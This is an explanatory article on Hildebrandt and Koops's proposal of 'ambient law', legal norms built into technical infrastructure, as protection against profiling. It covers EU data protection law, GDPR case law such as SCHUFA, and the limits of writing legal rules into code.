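# Hildebrandt and Koops on ambient law and legal protection against profiling

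## Why did Hildebrandt and Koops think written law could not protect people from profiling?

The legal scholars Mireille Hildebrandt and Bert-Jaap Koops published *The Challenges of Ambient Law and Legal Protection in the Profiling Era* in the *Modern Law Review* in 2010. The article is about profiling, which means using machines to find patterns in large sets of data and applying those patterns to people whose data match. Hildebrandt and Koops argued that written and printed law, or "law in the books", could not protect people from surroundings that profile them continuously and out of sight. They proposed supplementing it with "ambient law", legal norms expressed in the technical infrastructure. A democratic legislature would enact these norms, and people could challenge them in court.

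Hildebrandt is a lawyer and legal philosopher who worked at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in Belgium when the article was being prepared. Koops is a professor of regulation and technology at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Both belonged to FIDIS (Future of Identity in the Information Society), an EU-funded research network. Over five years, FIDIS brought together 24 partners, including universities and companies, in 13 EU countries. The EU's public record of the project, CORDIS's *Towards a global dependability and security framework*, lists profiling as one of the network's seven research activities. Much of the article's argument began in *A Vision of Ambient Law*, a report that Hildebrandt and Koops edited for the network in 2007.

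### Ambient Intelligence and the three steps of profiling

Hildebrandt and Koops were worried about Ambient Intelligence, a vision from the late 1990s of environments that sense people, infer their preferences and adapt without waiting for a request. The electronics company Philips and the European Commission both invested heavily in it. Sensors and radio tags in rooms, products and vehicles would recognise a person and their situation, and software would then adjust the heating, the lighting, the news on display or the offers in a shop. There would be no keyboard or screen to consult. FIDIS described this as a shift "from interactive to proactive computing", and thought users would lose control however comfortable they felt. In 2010 Ambient Intelligence was still mostly a plan, so much of the article is about what would follow if the plan succeeded.

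The plan depended on profiling, because sensors alone produce a huge number of readings about location, movement and temperature, most of them meaningless. To turn these readings into predictions, a company or public body collects the data, mines them for patterns, and applies the resulting profiles to people.

Social scientists have usually started with a hypothesis and tested it on a sample, whereas data-mining software derives hypotheses by searching a whole database for correlations that nobody had proposed. The people who supply the data in the first step need not be the people to whom the profile is applied in the third. A shop can use data about a hundred thousand strangers to work out what customers of a certain type tend to do next, and apply the result to someone who walks in for the first time.

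The software finds group profiles, which are patterns that link a type of person to a behaviour, a risk or an ability. Some group profiles hold for every member of the group. All bachelors, for example, are unmarried. Most mined profiles are "non-distributive", meaning that they hold for the group on average but not for each person in it. Hildebrandt and Koops gave the example of a group of people with a certain combination of traits who have, on average, a 67 per cent chance of developing Parkinson's disease. One member of the group may have a risk of only 5 per cent because of other facts that the profile leaves out.

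For example, an average risk of 67 per cent could come from a group in which 30 people out of 100 have a 5 per cent risk and the other 70 have a risk of about 94 per cent. The average is correct but describes nobody in the group. An insurer that charged all 100 people as 67 per cent risks would misjudge every customer, the 30 low-risk ones by a very wide margin. Checking the data for accuracy would not reveal the problem, since every entry could be true.

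### Four vulnerabilities

Hildebrandt and Koops identified four ways profiling leaves people vulnerable, the first of which is error. The Parkinson's case is one example. More ordinary errors include a wrong entry in a database, a chance correlation, and a match with the wrong person. Software that acts on such a match may treat a harmless person as a danger or overlook someone who needs help.

The next vulnerability, a loss of autonomy and privacy, does not depend on any error and grows as profiles get better. Hildebrandt and Koops imagined a person on the verge of becoming a vegetarian, whose behaviour reveals this before she has told anyone. They included two invented figures, 83 per cent and 23 per cent, of the sort a seller could use to calculate how likely she is to change her diet and how far a well-timed message would influence her. A business with an interest in meat could then try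 to sway her while she was still deciding. Advertisers have always tried to persuade people, but someone who sees a butcher's poster can recognise its purpose and discount it. The would-be vegetarian does not know that anyone has guessed her intention or that the messages she receives depend on the guess. She also loses privacy, even though she disclosed no secret, because the software inferred her intention from facts that looked trivial.

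The article's example of discrimination was a shop that charges customers different prices without their knowing. Price differences are not wrong in themselves. Students and pensioners pay less at many museums, and people accept this partly because the prices are posted at the door. But refined profiles let a seller divide customers much more finely and show each of them only one price, so they cannot bargain, compare or complain. They also cannot tell whether the seller is dividing them on grounds the law forbids, such as ethnic origin, because an innocent-looking attribute can stand in for a protected one. FIDIS's *The need for a paradigm shift*, a chapter of the 2007 report, concluded that people can challenge an unfair automated decision only if they know that it was made and on what grounds.

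The last vulnerability is a lack of due process, the legal guarantee that people hear the case against them and can answer it. In the example Hildebrandt and Koops give, a borrower finds a library account blocked and must then find out why and whom to persuade that it was a mistake. They took the example from Daniel Steinbock, an American law professor who studied how governments match and mine records. In the abstract of his article, which beSpacific carried, Steinbock counted 199 data-matching and data-mining programmes that US federal agencies were running or planning. He found that almost all the anti-terrorist decisions in these programmes lacked even rudimentary procedures for notice or a hearing.

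Even a hearing may not be enough. Danielle Citron, another American law professor whose work the article drew on, pointed out that hearing officers tend to presume that computer systems are infallible. She also observed that programmers alter legal rules when they turn them into code, in ways that neither courts nor the public can review. Steinbock and Citron were both writing about existing government systems in the United States, so the due process point has better evidence behind it than the vegetarian case, which is a thought experiment.

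### Why people need to know how others see them

Hildebrandt and Koops connected these harms through a theory of personal identity that they took from the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who distinguished two senses of identity. *Idem* identity is sameness, which allows an observer to recognise someone as the same individual as yesterday, or as the same kind of person as somebody else. *Ipse* identity is selfhood, a person's own sense of being the one who acts, makes promises and answers for them. A profile deals only with *idem* identity, because it places a person in a category by comparing attributes from the outside.

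It can still affect *ipse*, because people form their sense of self partly by looking at themselves through other people's eyes. A new employee who notices that her colleagues think she is shy may accept the description or try to prove them wrong, and either way she is working out who she is. To do this, she has to be able to anticipate how others see her. She can do that fairly well with colleagues, because she shares a language and habits with them and can always ask. She has no comparable way to anticipate how profiling software will classify her. The software sorts her into categories whose names she may never learn, and her environment then changes accordingly, so she adjusts to the changes without knowing what is behind them.

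This is why Hildebrandt thought of privacy less as secrecy than as freedom from unreasonable constraints on the construction of one's own identity, a definition associated with the information scholar Philip Agre. In *Who is Profiling Who?* (2009), she added that autonomy should not be reduced to a right to withhold consent when people have no idea what the processing of their data will lead to.

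Without some limit, the argument would prove too much. Neighbours, employers and bank managers have always kept some opinions to themselves, and few people would say that each hidden opinion damages somebody's selfhood. The argument depends on the word "unreasonable" and on the difference in scale. A bank manager's private opinion affects one relationship, whereas Hildebrandt and Koops had in mind an environment that acts on hidden opinions everywhere and all day, and that holds far more knowledge about its inhabitants than they hold about it.

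### The gaps in the 1995 directive

The European Union already had a law for such problems, Directive 95/46/EC (1995), which member states had to carry over into national law. It protected "personal data", defined as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Its preamble excluded data made anonymous in such a way that nobody could identify the person any longer.

That definition fit the three steps of profiling unevenly. Collection fell under the directive where sensors recorded identifiable people. Mining might not, because a company could strip out the names first, and a pattern showing that people with traits A and B tend to do C relates to no one in particular. The directive applied again when the company used the pattern, because a credit score in a named customer's file is information about that customer. But the group profile behind the score and the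 method that produced it remained outside the directive. A customer who refused to share her own data gained little, since the profile might rest entirely on other people's data. To decide whether somebody was identifiable, the directive took account of all the means that anyone was reasonably likely to use, so some supposedly anonymous data stayed within its scope. Group profiles were therefore often beyond its reach, though not always. Hildebrandt wrote in the 2009 paper that profiling calls for "both more and less than the protection of personal data".

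Two articles of the European Union directive dealt more directly with profiling. Article 12 gave people a right of access to data about them and, at least for the decisions covered by Article 15, to "knowledge of the logic involved" in automatic processing. Article 15 gave every person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision had legal effects or significantly affected them, and if the processing evaluated personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness or conduct.

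This rule had wide exceptions, although it seems to forbid exactly what Ambient Intelligence would do. An automated decision was lawful in the course of a contract if the person got what they had asked for, or if there were suitable safeguards, such as a chance to give their point of view. It was also lawful if another law authorised it and provided safeguards. The word "solely" created another loophole, because a clerk's routine approval of the computer's output could put a decision outside the article. In an intelligent environment, which adjusts itself too fast for any clerk to take part, the word "significantly" would have mattered more than "solely". A slightly higher price or a different order of news items hardly counts as significant on its own, and a day in such an environment would consist of hundreds of these small adjustments.

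Above all, both articles worked only if people used them. Someone who does not notice that a decision has been made will not object to it or ask for the logic behind it. A person who did ask might learn little, because under the preamble the right must not adversely affect trade secrets or intellectual property, although this could not justify refusing all information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has since replaced the directive, requires that people who ask for access be told of the existence of automated decision-making, "including profiling" (Fraunhofer FOKUS, *GDPR Article 15*).

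European Union law required those who processed personal data to identify themselves to the people concerned and state their purposes. They also had to notify a supervisory authority, which kept a public register. But a customer who reads that a shop processes data "for marketing purposes" cannot learn from this which category they have been placed in or what follows from it. The law also allowed exemptions, for instance where data came from a third party and informing everyone would take disproportionate effort, particularly in statistical work.

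Hildebrandt and Koops also considered enforcement weak. Supervisory authorities could investigate, order the erasure of data and ban processing, and individuals could sue for compensation, but they saw little sign that these powers worked in practice. The authorities had few resources, and the violations leave hardly any trace that an outsider could find. FIDIS also warned that a law that visibly fails to work loses legitimacy, and that its failure may breed distrust of the new technologies.

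The remaining problem was that the directive's principles conflicted with data mining. Article 6 required that data be "adequate, relevant and not excessive" for the purpose of collection, and prohibited further processing incompatible with that purpose. Lawyers call these requirements data minimisation and purpose limitation. Data mining needs as much data as possible, and nobody can specify the purpose of a pattern before finding it. FIDIS called data mining and these requirements "entirely at odds", and concluded that Ambient Intelligence could not develop under the existing rules.

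If a technology can exist only by breaking the law, the usual conclusion is that the law is working and the technology should not exist in that form. FIDIS considered this objection, but doubted that the law was strong enough to stop the development. It also questioned whether a law based on an increasingly outdated view of the world ought to stop it. The first point is a prediction about power and the second is a value judgment. Someone who rejects the second has no reason to regard data minimisation as a defect in the directive. But even a firm opponent of Ambient Intelligence has to worry about the other gaps, such as rights that nobody knows when to use.

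### The claim that modern law depends on print

The complaints so far concern a particular statute, and a legislature could in principle meet most of them with a better one. It could extend the definition of personal data to group profiles, narrow the exceptions in Article 15 and give the authorities more money. Hildebrandt and Koops also made a more fundamental claim, that modern law takes its character from the printing press. If they were right, even a better statute would have the limits of written text.

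FIDIS's *From oral to written law* gives the history behind the claim. In societies without writing, law is kept in memory and ritual, and it reaches only as far as people can meet face to face. Writing lets a ruler address people he will never see, but he cannot control how distant readers understand the text, and somebody has to interpret it. Printing strengthened both effects. Identical copies allowed kings to govern large territories through officials who all had the same instructions. There were also so many texts that lawyers had to arrange them into codes, rank the sources of law and develop doctrines that limited interpretation. Since the ruler could not fix the meaning of the code once and for all, citizens could use the same code to resist his control by disputing what it meant, in time before independent judges.

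Hildebrandt (2010), in *Law at a Crossroads*, a paper she first presented in 2008, focused on time. Printed law brings "delays and hesitations" before a court applies it, and she regarded these as the conditions for critical reasoning and a fair trial. Real-time computing removes them because the software in an intelligent environment observes, infers and acts at once, leaving no time for anyone to ask whether the rule applies or the facts are right. FIDIS's *From modern law to ambient law?* described the same change as a move from interpretation to simulation, and from procedural safeguards that rest on reflection to automatic decisions in real time. It also warned that computer code could create a new literate class on which everyone else would depend, whereas printed codes went together with mass literacy, so ordinary people could read the law and take part in making it.

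Hildebrandt and Koops saw the delay that comes with print as the source of legal protection, because it leaves room for dispute. But the same delay makes printed law fail against profiling, because the dispute starts long after the environment has acted, if it starts at all. They did not want to give up the room for dispute to gain speed, so they insisted on courts and legislatures even for norms in technical form.

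FIDIS claimed that present law is "unthinkable" without the printing press, but the case of China, discussed in its chapter on modern law, complicates this claim. Printing flourished there long before Gutenberg without comparable effects on law. FIDIS attributed the difference to the script, because woodblocks for Chinese characters lacked the flexibility of a small set of movable letters. That may be right, but China and Europe also differed in their courts, churches, cities and forms of government, and a comparison of two cases cannot separate these causes from the alphabet. Scholars of communication had argued for years about the effects of media. By 2002, when *Communications Revolutions and Legal Culture: An Elusive Relationship* reviewed books on law and electronic media by Ethan Katsh and by Ronald Collins and David Skover, those who expected a medium to have the same effects everywhere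 were losing ground to those who looked at the local context.

Hildebrandt later worded the claim more carefully. COHUBICOL's *Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity*, a study from a research project built on her work, holds that print neither caused nor logically implied the rule of law, but "merely afforded" it. "Affordance" is the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers to those who live in it, for good or ill. On this reading, print made a certain kind of legal protection possible, and people then had to build the institutions that provided it. The Chinese case does not contradict this version, because an opportunity can go unused. But this version also predicts less. If institutions provided much of the protection in the age of print, they might do so in the age of sensors too, and the change of medium would not by itself show that written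 law can no longer protect people.

Written law can regulate machines that act faster than courts, so their speed does not show that it is powerless against profiling either. It regulates cars largely by telling manufacturers beforehand what brakes to fit, and a statute could treat the makers of intelligent environments in the same way. In the moment of danger, though, the brake protects the pedestrian, and the legal text helps only because somebody has built what it requires. Hildebrandt and Koops wanted the legislature to concern itself with the technology that provides the protection.

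## What is ambient law, and how was it meant to work?

Hildebrandt and Koops wanted some legal norms to be built into technology as well as written in statutes. FIDIS illustrated the idea in 2007 with a smart car that cannot start if it detects a drunk driver. Police and courts usually enforce a written rule against drunk driving after the drive, while the car applies the rule before the drive begins. But if a manufacturer built such a car without consulting anyone, Hildebrandt and Koops would not have called the result law, because their definition depends as much on who makes the rule and who can challenge it as on the technology.

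### Where the idea came from

FIDIS developed the term in its working papers. *Workshop on Ambient Law* reproduces an early definition of ambient law as legal regulation that is integrated with computer code, for instance on a person's handheld computer, and governs her dealings with an intelligent environment. In December 2006 Hildebrandt, Koops and their colleagues adopted a shorter working definition, "the articulation of legal rules in technological infrastructure". Ten researchers, most of them lawyers, met in Brussels the following month to plan the report that Hildebrandt and Koops would edit. Hildebrandt's draft for the meeting proposed making data protection effective by using the same technology it guards against.

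Hildebrandt (2008) devoted a chapter to ambient law, *A Vision of Ambient Law*, in *Regulating Technologies*, edited by Roger Brownsword and Karen Yeung. The 2007 report of the same title credits her with the concept and cites the then-forthcoming chapter. FIDIS's *Summary of the conceptual exploration* traces the term to two earlier reports from the network.

Ambient law had two main intellectual sources. One was "code as law", the American law professor Lawrence Lessig's idea that software and technical design regulate behaviour as laws do. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), Lessig counted code among four regulators, alongside law, markets and social norms. For example, a website that refuses an order until the customer enters a date of birth regulates that customer quite effectively, even if no legislature enacted the requirement.

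The other source was the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's work on designing technology around chosen values. She understood privacy as "contextual integrity", meaning that information should flow in ways that suit the setting in which it was shared. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to an employer. FIDIS's *Conceptualisation of Ambient Law* recounts that Nissenbaum worked with John Mitchell of Stanford University to express parts of this theory in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. A computer can then check a rule such as "the hospital may send the record only if the patient has already agreed". This was useful to Hildebrandt and Koops because it suggested that at least some fairly subtle privacy norms could be expressed in code.

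Lessig showed that design regulates people, and Nissenbaum showed that designers can deliberately build values into it. FIDIS considered ambient law new because it required the built-in norms to be "constituted as legal norms", which means they need democratic legitimacy and must be open to challenge in court.

### Why a legislature and a court have to be involved

A company can change its software overnight, without the debate a statute requires, so a government that expected to lose a vote could ask manufacturers for a design change instead. FIDIS warned of this when it criticised the view that law and technology are "interchangeable instruments of regulation". If the only question is which tool works better, nobody has a reason to ask who authorised it. FIDIS associated the view with the early work of Joel Reidenberg, an American law professor who wrote in 1998 about formulating information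 policy through technology.

Some critics of code as law had objected that engineers design technology outside democratic decision-making. The discussion paper for the Brussels workshop accepted this but drew the opposite conclusion, that if devices have such an influence on what people can do, political institutions should develop ways to make decisions about them.

How a legislature would do so is less clear. FIDIS acknowledged that building the technology would require the help of many public and private bodies. Each would make choices that the statute leaves open, such as how certain the car sensor's reading must be and how long the engine stays locked. FIDIS wanted software engineers to disclose which norms they had embedded and where, in a form that others could audit, and thought this would probably require open-source software. It left the mechanisms for ensuring legitimacy to further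 research. FIDIS therefore made enactment part of the definition of ambient law but did not settle how much of the design a legislature would have to approve.

The requirement of a court addresses a different problem, which is that a rule that enforces itself removes the room for dispute that printed law leaves. If fumes from a cleaning product set off the car's alcohol sensor, or a driver just over the limit needs to get an injured child to hospital, a police officer or judge could take this into account, but the ignition lock cannot. Hildebrandt and Koops therefore insisted on contestability, the possibility of challenging a rule or decision, in the last resort before a court.

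Court review comes too late to help a driver whose car won't start that night, but a judge can still award compensation or order a design change that helps later drivers. The workshop plan also added a check between the legislature and the courts by requiring public bodies that use such technology to follow the principles of fair and transparent administration.

These conditions explain why ambient law had to complement written law rather than replace it. Legislatures enact texts, and a judge who reviews a device needs a text to compare it with. FIDIS sometimes used "ambient law" for the written and built-in rules together, but the term usually means only the built-in rules. FIDIS did not expect all law to take this form. It turned to ambient law because data protection statutes in particular were failing.

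The conditions also exclude much useful software. FIDIS counted privacy tools as ambient law only insofar as they become part of the legal framework. A program that someone downloads to block tracking is not ambient law, even if it works exactly like one that a statute requires, because its maker can withdraw it and shops are free to refuse customers who use it.

### Hiding, seeing and "smart opacity"

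The mechanism combined two kinds of tool. Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) hide or limit personal data, for example by giving people a pseudonym that works in only one shop and can't be linked to their activity elsewhere. Transparency-enhancing technologies (TETs) show people how others are profiling them and how that may affect them.

PETs alone were not enough, because those available in 2007 dealt with personal data and did nothing about group profiles. A customer might conceal her name, address and past purchases and still match a profile because of the route she takes through a shop. If she concealed everything, the environment could not do anything for her. To hide selectively, she would have to know which parts of her behaviour give her away, and for that she would need to know which profiles her behaviour matches.

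That knowledge was supposed to come from the TETs. A person would carry a device, at the time a handheld computer or PDA, with software that acted as her proxy and talked directly to the machines around her. FIDIS credited the idea of such a proxy to Roger Clarke, who had written about the "digital persona" in 1994. The proxy would have several tasks when its owner walked into an intelligent shop:

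1. It would identify the company collecting data about her and anyone else with access to the data.
2. It would read the purposes the company had declared, and check whether the company kept to them.
3. It would negotiate over what data to hand over, following her preferences but staying within rules that neither side could waive.
4. It would keep a history of what she had disclosed, compare the company's records with her own accurate data, and demand corrections.
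5. It would find out which profiles the shop might apply to her and warn her if one could put her at a disadvantage.

Most of these tasks turn duties from the 1995 directive into something a machine can check, but the last one needed a new right. FIDIS proposed that citizens should have access to any profile that someone may use to categorise them, even if the profile came entirely from other people's data. FIDIS was concerned with how a company could use the profile and whether it could affect a person's opportunities and risks. The new right would have closed the gap left by the definition of personal data.

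The right and the tool depended on each other. According to FIDIS, a right of access to profiles means nothing if the infrastructure gives people no technical way to see them, or if people cannot understand what they find. The tool would also be of little use without the right, because a shop has no commercial reason to reveal how it sorts its customers.

Once warned, a person could go along with the environment, change her behaviour, or complain that the profile rested on unjust criteria. The warning would also let her hide information selectively, which Hildebrandt and Koops called "smart opacity". For example, if the would-be vegetarian's device told her that a seller had guessed her intention because she browsed lentil recipes and skipped the meat counter, she could hide those two things and still let the shop know about her nut allergy. She could also leave everything visible and discount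 the advertisements for steak, knowing why they had appeared.

Sellers would object that people who know a profile can also game it. A borrower who learns what a reliable borrower looks like can imitate one without becoming more reliable. The objection is stronger for credit and fraud than for advertising, where a company can hardly claim a right to influence people who do not know what it is doing. A general right of access to profiles would cover both cases unless a legislature chose to treat them differently.

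Nobody wants to approve hundreds of small adjustments a day, so FIDIS expected the device to learn when its owner usually accepts what the environment does and when she wants to be asked. FIDIS also expected it to translate the profiling into terms she could follow. But a device that learns her preferences is profiling her too. It would hold an unusually complete record of her habits and control what comes to her attention, so it would need the safeguards that FIDIS wanted for the environment.

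In 2007 the technology for ambient law was, in FIDIS's words, "largely theoretical". FIDIS cited P3P as one existing component, a standard that let a browser compare a website's stated privacy policy with the user's preferences. Many PETs existed but few people used them, and researchers had produced only some of the components of a TET.

### Three imagined worlds

The 2007 report told three stories about life with Ambient Intelligence to show what was at stake. FIDIS's *Scenarios* explains that they were illustrations, not predictions, of a period 5 to 25 years ahead. The main choice they presented was who would "push the buttons".

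In the provider-centred world, companies and public bodies control the environment and share data freely, without asking users for consent. The software makes life comfortable unless it guesses wrongly, which irritates people. Providers can also manipulate users, who do not realise how many of their preferences they have revealed. In the user-centred world, each person carries a device that controls what data leaves it. This protects privacy, but people must constantly make decisions, and the environment has too little data to anticipate what they want. The workshop's organisers wondered whether this second world counted as Ambient Intelligence at all, since the intelligence seemed to lie with the user.

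Hildebrandt and Koops favoured a third scenario, which combines user control with an environment that still acts on its own initiative. People share data with the environment so that it can remain smart, and in return they learn about the profiles applied to them. FIDIS called the aim "minimisation of knowledge asymmetry", in contrast to the data minimisation required by the directive.

FIDIS's *A Vision of Ambient Law* sets this third story, about a schoolgirl named Zoe in an imagined 2017, "In the Kingdom Of Ambient Law". Suppose a girl like Zoe uses learning software at school that matches her to a profile of pupils who tend to give up on mathematics, and begins to offer her easier exercises. Without ambient law, she would notice only that the work had become easier, and might conclude that she was bad at it. Under the rules FIDIS proposed, her device would show her that she had been matched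 to this profile and which behaviour had led to the match, perhaps long pauses before her answers. She could influence the result by switching off the timing data or asking for harder exercises. If she thought the profile unfair, say because she pauses to translate the questions from another language, she could contest it, and the school would have to answer.

Her father's access is harder to settle. A parent has a good claim to know how a child is doing at school, but a much weaker one to read what she writes to her friends. Nissenbaum's theory suggests that his access should depend on the setting, so he might see the mathematics profile but not the messages. If he could see everything her device recorded, he could observe her through the tool meant to protect her from hidden observation. The right level of access probably also changes between the ages of eight and sixteen, so whoever builds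 the device needs a rule that can change with her age.

The stories are a weak argument for the third world, because their writers chose the two extremes and gave each a fault that a mixture would avoid. Much depends on whether an environment becomes less intelligent when it receives less data, and participants in the 2007 workshop disagreed about this. If software can anticipate people's needs from very little data, or from data that never leaves their own device, the user-centred world has much less of a drawback, and there is less reason to trade data minimisation for transparency.

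### What European law now offers

The GDPR gives real pupils, customers and borrowers in the European Union part of what Zoe was supposed to have. Article 22 keeps the 1995 directive's right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and adds explicit consent to the exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. When such a decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to receive, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions and an explanation of the decisions' significance and expected consequences.

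The EU Court of Justice has interpreted both articles broadly. *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023) concerned a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. Otherwise the woman would have had no way to get an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have had to. The judgment makes it harder for companies to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee routinely approve them.

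In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court decided that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not satisfy this requirement, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to what smart opacity requires, because it tells people which of their characteristics affected the decision.

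The credit agency had also invoked trade secrets, an obstacle to access that FIDIS had foreseen in 2006. The Court held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot rule out access in every case where a trade secret is at stake.

These rights still fall far short of a device that warns its owner in the shop. A company normally has a month to answer a request for access, and two more if the request is complex. By then the phone contract has gone to somebody else, and an intelligent environment would have made thousands of further adjustments. Companies must also announce significant automated decisions when they collect the data, but they usually do so in a privacy notice that few customers read and that does not tell them which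 profile they match. The judgments also leave the threshold of significance in place. A refused loan easily passes it, but an easier set of exercises or a reordered page of offers may not. The explanation covers how a person's own data were used in a decision about them, whereas FIDIS wanted access to every profile that someone might apply, including those not yet used.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new wording would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of when such decisions are lawful. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. Another provision in the package is closer to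 the 2007 plan and would require websites to respect machine-readable signals of a person's privacy choices. Software could then refuse or consent on someone's behalf, as the proxy was meant to do, but the person would learn nothing from the signal about the websites' profiles of them.

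## What are the limits of building law into technology?

Hildebrandt and Koops expected three kinds of difficulty with ambient law. Engineers might be unable to translate legal norms into technology without changing them. Even a faithful translation might lack legitimacy, and companies might have no reason to build the protective tools.

### Turning legal norms into code

Translating a legal norm into technology is hard even when the norm looks simple. Hildebrandt and Koops give the example of a European Union rule that cigarette lighters must be child-resistant, meaning that children under 51 months cannot operate them. A lighter cannot check age, so the manufacturer must rely on a rough proxy, such as thumb strength or the ability to make two movements in the right order. The resulting design may stop an adult with arthritis, whom the rule was not meant to exclude, yet fail to stop a strong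 and persistent three-year-old. A stiffer spring would stop more three-year-olds, but also more adults with arthritis.

The lighter rule contains a number, but many legal norms use open standards such as "reasonable care", and nobody can list beforehand all the facts that determine what is reasonable. Driving past a school at 40 kilometres an hour may be careful on a Sunday, but not when lessons end on a weekday, when the road is icy or when a ball rolls into it. Legislators often choose vague words so that judges can fit them to unforeseen cases. A programmer has to replace the vague word with a threshold. Hildebrandt's later *Freezing the Future and Scaling the Past* emphasises that the code fixes this threshold in advance, whereas a judge decides after hearing what happened.

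Programmers also make mistakes with rules that are fairly exact. Citron reported that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system between 2004 and 2007. She wanted public bodies to publish their source code, test it, and record the rules behind each decision so that the person affected could challenge it. She also wanted officials who relied on the software to learn how it goes wrong and to have to explain why they relied on it. Hildebrandt and Koops based their safeguards for ambient law on this work, including Citron's advice not to code rules that call for discretion.

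That advice is sensible, but it would exclude much of the law that ambient law was meant to preserve. The 1995 directive relied on words such as "excessive" and "significantly", which take judgment to apply. Under a strict reading of the safeguard, engineers could build in only measures such as deletion dates, encryption and access logs. These are useful, but a customer could not learn from them whether a profile treats her fairly.

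Koops soon grew more sceptical. In *Privacy regulation cannot be hardcoded* (2013), he and Ronald Leenes, a colleague at Tilburg, asked whether the duty of "privacy by design" in the draft GDPR could mean writing the requirements of data protection law into the software of an online business. They drew on ENDORSE, an EU-funded project to develop software that would help businesses comply with that law. Olislaegers (2012), in *Early Lessons Learned in the ENDORSE Project*, had already warned that it was far from straightforward to build software that could give proper legal guidance, or even enforce the law.

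Koops and Leenes found five complications with hard-coding, including the difficulty of deciding which requirements apply to a system and what to do when legal principles conflict. They concluded that regulators should not treat privacy by design as a way of making technology enforce rules, and that fostering the right mindset in the people who develop and run the systems would be more productive. They preferred "communication" to "code" as a regulatory method.

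A developer with the right mindset can respond to an unforeseen problem, which a fixed rule cannot do. But a customer can't inspect a mindset or challenge it in court, and a conscientious developer may work for a company that makes its money from profiling. If ambient law was meant to protect people who never learn they have been profiled, better attitudes among developers are a weak substitute for it. Koops and Leenes were arguing against coding data protection law wholesale, though, and their conclusion leaves room for particular technical protections.

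*Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection* (Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann, 2021) drew on a later test involving a prototype toy robot that roams a family's rooms and photographs its surroundings every few seconds. When the robot recognises a child, it stops and does something educational, such as playing a sing-along song. Lawyers and computer scientists worked together to make its data flows comply with the GDPR.

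Programming a robot to determine its legal ground for processing data proved difficult. The GDPR lists several grounds, such as consent, a contract or the company's legitimate interests, but does not rank them. Software has to check them in some order, so whoever writes it creates a ranking that no legislature adopted. The robot may also choose the wrong ground because it must choose one to continue.

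Data minimisation also conflicts with the company's duty to be able to prove that a parent consented. The company must also notice when the child becomes old enough to consent for herself. To do both, it will probably store the child's name and date of birth, so the robot would collect more information about her to comply with a law meant to limit such collection.

Fairness was even harder to build in. Engineers can test whether the robot recognises children's faces equally well across ethnic groups. A large difference would be good evidence of a problem, but a small one would not prove that the robot is fair, because European courts judge indirect discrimination in context and have not always done so in the same way. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues thought it likely that no system would ever fully satisfy the principle.

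Hildebrandt and Koops proposed "softcoding" instead of hard-coding. A softcoded system keeps its legal parameters outside the program, in an open document that people and machines can read, and loads them while it runs. In their example, the age at which children can consent to data processing is 15 in France and 13 in Belgium. If a family with a 14-year-old moved from Lille to Ghent, the family's robot would look up the Belgian figure and ask the child, rather than her parents, for consent. A hard-coded robot would need new software. Users and judges could also read the document to see which rule the robot was following.

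Softcoding makes rules easier to update and inspect, but somebody still has to decide what "fair" or "legitimate" means before writing it into the document. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not by itself solve such problems of translating law into code. Koops and Leenes had also noted that a separate "policy engine" makes rules easier to change, but this did not alter their conclusion. Softcoding therefore helps keep coded law up to date but does little to stop the code from misstating the law in the first place.

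Building law into technology works best for rules that consist of lists, numbers and calculations. A New Zealand government team rewrote the Rates Rebate Act, which gives tax relief to homeowners on low incomes, first in a structured form of English and then in the programming language Python. The team considered this feasible for laws that depend on factual information and prescribe a process officials repeat many times. COHUBICOL concluded that some of these projects, known as "Rules as Code", could strengthen legal protection, but that others treat law as nothing more than rules and neglect the procedures through which people dispute what the rules mean.

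### Must people be able to break the rules?

Translating law into code perfectly would raise a different worry. Guenther, in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, examines the hope that AI could give every legal norm a single correct answer in each case and prevent all deviance from it. Preventing all deviance could alarm someone even if the code had no errors, because nobody would be able to break the law.

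In *Criteria for normative technology* (2008), Koops tried to work out when such technology is acceptable. His most basic criteria were human rights and other moral values, the rule of law, and democracy. The more practical ones included transparency, accountability, flexibility and user choice. Hildebrandt and Koops used these criteria in their 2010 article to ask what would make ambient law legitimate. A lock that keeps drunk people from driving might do well on safety but still fail because its maker set the threshold in secret. The criteria can also conflict. For instance, a device that gives its user more choice may protect other road users less.

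The British legal theorist Roger Brownsword argued that a moral community needs people who do the right thing because they have decided to, which requires that they could have done otherwise. Someone who pays for her shopping because the shop doors would not open otherwise has not shown that she is honest. On this view, technology that makes wrongdoing impossible damages moral life even when the rule is good. The loss is greater when the rule is bad, because people have often changed unjust laws by openly breaking them.

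Karen Yeung, Brownsword's co-editor, thought the damage might be more limited. Her example, which Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues retell, is a car that stops automatically at every red light. A driver who wants to run people over can no longer do it by ignoring the light, but he can find another way to hurt them and remains responsible if he does. A driver who usually stops but sometimes gives in to temptation loses the option of running the light and the credit for resisting it. A good Samaritan rushing to an emergency has to look for other ways to help, and deserves praise for trying. All three remain moral agents. However, each loses only one option, whereas an intelligent environment might restrict people in this way constantly.

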